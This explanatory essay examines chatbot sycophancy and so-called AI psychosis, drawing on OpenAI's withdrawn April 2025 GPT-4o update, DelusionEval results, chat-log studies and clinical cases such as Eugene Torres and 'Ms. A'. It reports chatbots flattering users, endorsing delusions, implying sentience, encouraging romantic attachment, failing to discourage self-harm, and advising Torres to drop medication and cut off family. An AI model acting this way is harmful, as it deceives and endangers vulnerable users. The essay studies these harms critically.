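Developers can make a chatbot more or less agreeable, sometimes by accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI's release checks did not test specifically for sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

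Nielsen and Osler report that OpenAI made GPT-5, released in August 2025, less agreeable after a public outcry about sycophancy. Many users found it cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it friendlier again. A model can be friendly without endorsing false beliefs, as Osler expects OpenAI to argue, but the two are hard to separate in training. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistakes.

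The strongest evidence for technical fixes comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots. After each user message, they gave a newer model the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. Another model then judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm. The researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot showed the behaviour in question, so the figures in the first row are high by design.

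| Model replying | Replies with delusional behaviour | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% | Discouraged harm in 25.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | Facilitated harm in 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | Sycophantic in 37.6%, the most of any model tested |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | Sycophantic in 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Discouraged harm in 63.2% |
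| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | Discouraged harm in 5.0% |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, because both generated new replies to the same excerpts. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in half of its replies, and GPT-5.4 in less than a sixth. But newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreeing less did not make a model protective either. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model tested, but it hardly ever discouraged people from harming themselves or others.

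Some safeguards weakened in long conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, the models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0% without them. Because the users' side of each conversation was fixed, Moore and colleagues could not tell whether a better reply would have changed anyone's mind. Developers have since released newer models.

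### What a chatbot cannot check

Osler doubts that better training will be enough. She told Nautilus that a chatbot can look up the capital of France but cannot check whether she has a presentation tomorrow, and that she would not want to use one that kept asking if she was sure. She adds in the preprint that much of what people confide is interpretation, which no record could confirm or refute.

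Osler is right about verification, but a listener can doubt a story without verifying it. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum's readers had decided that the poster was. The models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases. Because the posts were chosen for the readers' verdict, the figures do not compare people and models in general. But the readers had only the poster's side, so their verdicts show that a one-sided account can contain enough to raise doubts about it. GPT-5.4 also endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o, though it had no more access to users' lives. And objecting to Chail's plan to kill the Queen did not require checking his private life.

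In the calculation with five affirmations, a chatbot with no information about a claim should leave the odds of its being true unchanged. Osler's argument therefore shows that a chatbot often cannot correct private beliefs, but not that it must strengthen them.

Osler's case is stronger when the user's story sounds plausible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that simulated users expressed subtly. A chatbot can also support a belief without stating agreement, by giving practical advice that assumes the belief is true, as Claude did with the inheritance in the Swiss vault. Training a chatbot to flatter less might not change that. The impartial chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model protects its user because it has independent evidence, but a real chatbot has none about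 the user's marriage. Better training should therefore help most with outlandish claims and least with the one-sided accounts of break-ups and quarrels that Osler also counts as distributed delusions.

Brosnahan and Lipińska raise a different doubt, which is that users may not recognize a chatbot's objections as objections. For example, a user who is told that the system does not really understand may conclude that the system is not allowed to admit that it does. They do not measure how often this happens, and Chail said his chatbot's words about living did help to stop him.

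### Profit and regulation

Osler also argues that companies will not discourage intimate conversations, because those build the attachment that keeps people using the product. This fits the evidence that trial users liked the April update and that participants preferred Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its later models endorse fewer delusions, so commercial pressure has not prevented fixes, though it may affect which ones companies make. In the DelusionEval tests, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour about half as often as the much older GPT-4 Turbo, but it was roughly as sycophantic, at about 21%.

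In the Nautilus interview, Osler rejects the idea that it is too late to regulate and points to Californian proposals for time limits, usage flags and age restrictions. She thinks it is worthwhile for users to choose blunter settings, but says that chatbots' appeal is social and that settings do little to change it. She admits that she loves talking to Claude herself. She is also very worried about advertising inside conversations, which making chatbots less flattering would not prevent. She expects people to stop noticing the advertising, as they did with sponsored search results.

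## What the reported cases and chat logs show

Experiments show that flattery makes people surer of their side in a quarrel, but not that it helps make anyone delusional. A chatbot could appear in a person's delusions without having contributed to them, as radio and television have for decades. Two cases from 2025 are detailed enough to examine closely, though only one has a published medical history.

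### Eugene Torres

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, is Osler's example of a user whose chatbot elaborated on a belief. Most of what is public about him comes from Kashmir Hill's reporting for The New York Times, syndicated in The Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Torres began using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he started discussing simulation theory with it, the idea that the world people experience is artificial.

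ChatGPT seemed to confirm the theory. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) reports that it called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It reportedly encouraged him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends, and he did. Tom's Hardware reports that it also told him he would fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building.

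According to the Times story excerpted in Longreads (2025), Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. But he was taking medication for anxiety and sleep, and he already used ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal. The drugs are only partly a separate explanation for his break with reality, because he changed his doses on the chatbot's advice, which may be one of the ways it harmed him.

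The technology blogger John Gruber objected to Hill's opening claim that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025) saw plenty of evidence that the chatbot fed Torres's delusions and none that it caused them, which is a fair reading of this single case.

Torres's case clearly shows the affirmation and elaboration that Osler describes, and he acted on what he read. It fits the companionship half of her account less well. According to Hill, Torres thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine with superhuman knowledge, so he seems to have trusted it mainly as a tool.

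### The woman who looked for her brother

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had both the clinical history and the chat logs of "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that she had no previous psychosis or mania, but had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate.

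A woman began using GPT-4o after 36 hours on call without proper sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She gave the chatbot details about him through another sleepless night and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

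Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5. She named it Alfred, after Batman's butler, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she was short of sleep again after air travel and once more believed she was in touch with her brother. The hospital readmitted her.

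Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs before the first admission that the chatbot clearly had a facilitating or mediating role in forming the delusion. The second delusion, they say, arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests to them that sleep loss, stimulants and Ms. A's own "magical thinking" could have been enough. The two episodes are hard to compare, though, because by the second she had already held the belief once and had stopped taking the drug that had helped.

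In Osler's terms, Ms. A supplied the premise, and the chatbot added detail and reassurance. It also raised objections, but she persisted. She understood how language models work, which fits Osler's view that such knowledge offers little protection. Yet she wanted her brother's company that night, and she seems to have treated the chatbot mostly as a way to reach him.

### Old delusions and new machines

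Sceptics can point out that people had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed. In 1810 James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885 the psychiatrist Kandinsky described a patient who believed that "currentors" were tormenting him by using a special machine to put images into his head. Nielsen and Osler cite both cases in the sceptical half of their 2026 paper, and quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that nobody has delusions about Jesuits without having heard of Jesuits. If delusions take their content from the surrounding culture, chatbots will appear in more of them as more people use chatbots, even if the chatbots do no harm.

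Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, make the same argument, citing patients who believed they were receiving personal messages through radio, television and online platforms. They regard "AI psychosis" as a new presentation of a familiar illness. But they point out that books and films do not converse, and they think a system built to be agreeable can affirm a delusion more easily than earlier media could.

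Vulnerable people may also seek chatbots out. Someone in the early stages of psychosis often feels that something is wrong and wants an explanation, and a chatbot will discuss it all night. Heavy use would then be correlated with delusions even if the illness had caused the use.

The last sceptical argument is about the number of cases. Nielsen and Osler say that, with so many people using chatbots, clinics should be seeing far more cases if chatbots could induce psychosis from nothing. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but that it never came. Many cases should also arise by coincidence alone. If, for illustration, one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 80,000 people a year among 800 million users, and some of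 them will have been talking to a chatbot about their delusions.

This counts heavily against the idea that chatbots are a strong and common cause of psychosis. It is much weaker evidence on whether they make psychosis worse, or start it sooner, in a small group of susceptible people. Nielsen and Osler think chatbots may "kindle or aggravate" existing problems, but doubt that they induce psychosis in someone with no predisposition.

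### What the label is for

Nielsen and Osler's argument against a new diagnosis applies however many people are affected. The name "AI psychosis" groups patients by what their delusions are about, which is a poor guide to what is wrong with them. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead a person to believe that the neighbours are spying, but they need different treatment. Some definitions are so broad that they would count worsening anxiety as psychosis. The term "AI-induced psychosis" also implies that AI is the cause. Nielsen and Osler compare this to speaking of "job loss psychosis", since such events rarely cause psychosis on their own.

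Nielsen and Osler also worry about stigma, because people who love a chatbot, or hold an odd belief it has encouraged, may hide this from relatives and doctors for fear of seeming mad. They suggest that attachment may even be an appropriate response to a product whose makers designed it to win affection.

They still think the term is politically useful. It is eye-catching and draws attention to the companies' design choices, and where regulation is weak it may be one of the few ways to put pressure on those companies. This position is uncomfortable because the term gets its force from a causal claim that they think nobody has established.

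Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, give more weight to the benefits of clinical recognition. A recognised category could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and let regulators log harms as they log the side effects of medicines. They also argue that a delusion that a chatbot helps to build turn by turn differs from one that is merely about technology. But they prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open. They recommend taking a "technological history" from patients whether or not the diagnosis is adopted, which would secure much of the practical benefit without defining a new disease.

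### Inside nineteen people's conversations

Chat logs at least show what the chatbots wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many of these people came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as "expresses suicidal thoughts", and used a Google model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560, the model's labels matched the human raters' majority judgment 77.9% of the time.

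The chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. In one passage, Moore and colleagues say that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed some mark of sycophancy, a category that includes affirming the user's views. In another, they say more than 70%.

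The sycophancy figure should be read with some caution because it includes reflective summaries, which a good therapist also offers, and there was no comparison group of untroubled users. The figure for grand significance is harder to attribute to ordinary politeness, which rarely involves telling people that they are about to change history.

The logs also bear on Osler's quasi-Other, which does not require users to believe that the chatbot is sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages. Because these users often believed that the chatbot was sentient, the logs show extreme cases of companionship and provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

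### Which way the influence runs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, asked whether the chatbots were only echoing their users. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, evidently the same logs, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

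In the statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades over subsequent turns. The model includes four such effects: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each party's on its own later messages. For each effect, Mehta and colleagues estimated its initial strength and how many turns it takes to halve. They then calculated how much each effect had built up, on average, over the real conversations.

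| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The last column is on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 1.09 means the odds of a delusional message are about three times what they would otherwise be, and 0.38 means about one and a half times.

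When Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user, it predicted the conversations significantly less well. This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely repeat what users bring. Users had a much stronger immediate effect on chatbots than chatbots had on users, but their effect faded so fast that the chatbot's influence was larger after about two turns.

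This supports the mutual reinforcement that Osler and others describe. It fits less well with her claim that a conversation with a chatbot always centres on the user, because the largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a delusional claim it makes influences later ones. Mehta and colleagues compare this process to a flywheel. One user in Moore and colleagues' study began by asking for fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

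The idea that a chatbot mostly reflects what users tell it leaves out how much the chatbot was building on its own words. Osler could answer that the user is still central as the subject of the conversation, which seems right, since many of the chatbot's messages are about how important the user is.

Mehta and colleagues also conclude that self-consistency matters more than sycophancy, but these labels may mislead. If a user writes "go on" and the chatbot continues the delusional story, the user has endorsed nothing, so in the researchers' model the continuation counts as an effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages, even though the chatbot may be doing what the user wants.

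The 19 people had suffered badly enough to seek help or publicity, so they cannot represent users in general. According to human raters, about a third of the user messages that the machine labelled delusional were not. The method, Granger causality, tests whether earlier chatbot messages improve predictions of later user messages, but it cannot rule out a hidden common cause. For example, if a user grows more manic over a sleepless night, their prompts may draw wilder replies before they contain open delusions, and the chatbot will appear to have caused the delusions. An experiment could test whether it did, but researchers would have to try to make people delusional.

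### Reports from users and families

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had gathered through an online form, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of those, the person reporting also said that the chatbot had validated the beliefs.

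Osler's account might lead one to expect validation in more than half of the cases. The true share could be above half, because the form that relatives and friends completed did not ask about validation. The form did ask whether the person thought the AI was conscious, which may be one reason why this belief was the most common theme, at 46.1% of the delusional cases.

About a third of all the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. These figures are weak evidence that most of the people had previously been well. Users mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis in 54.7% of their reports, but relatives and friends did so in 8.9% of theirs, and nobody checked the medical records.

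### What hospitals have recorded

Medical records avoid some of these problems. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 psychotic patients had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

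News coverage highlighted the finding that 61% of the cases (17 of 28) were first episodes, compared with 8 of the 28 patients who only had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 neutral users. This does not mean that 61% of first episodes involve chatbots. The people in the chatbot cases had not all been healthy before, either, since 25 of those 28 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3.

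In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offered the explanation that people whose psychosis is just beginning find it confusing and are "hungry for answers". This fits the sceptics' view, because the illness comes first and leads the patient to the chatbot. It also fits Osler's view if the chatbot's answers then help turn a vague unease into a belief.

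The raters could also class a chatbot as a "coauthor", which develops a harmful narrative with the patient through repeated dialogue. They put nobody in this category, the closest to hallucinating *with* AI, which seems less favourable to Osler's account. But they worked from clinicians' notes, which rarely record who contributed which part of a story. The UCSF psychiatrists could describe the chatbot's part in Ms. A's delusion because they had read the conversation.

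The notes probably miss cases as well. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to an Aarhus University release in Neuroscience News. Moore and colleagues put the number with possible harm from chatbots at 38. Doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told PsyPost that it had found only "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the number of missed cases is a guess until someone starts asking every patient.

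OpenAI said in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Au Yeung and colleagues work out as roughly 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% measures something different, although they think it "converges" with OpenAI's. Their figure covers more than three years and counts patients whose chatbot use seemed to make them worse, whereas OpenAI's counts users who seemed unwell in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with it.

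### Influence and the two harder claims

UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could settle much about chatbots' influence by showing whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use, which neither the 19 logs nor the Vanderbilt notes can reliably show.

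No such comparison will show that a delusion is literally distributed between a person and a chatbot, because two competing interpretations would predict the same results. Even if Mehta and colleagues' model is correct in every detail, Osler can read the loop as a single process of delusional thinking that includes the chatbot, while a critic of the extended mind can read it as one deluded person under strong outside influence.

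Researchers cannot tell from message labels whether a chatbot's agreement makes a belief feel shared. A user who writes that "this is a conversation between two sentient beings" has described the chatbot as someone else, but that doesn't show that a belief felt more real to the user because the chatbot seemed to hold it too. Torres apparently trusted ChatGPT for what it knew, and might have believed the same claims if he had found them through a search engine. To learn whether the sense of a shared belief mattered as well as that trust, researchers would have to ask people like him what the agreement was like, preferably before they had stopped believing.
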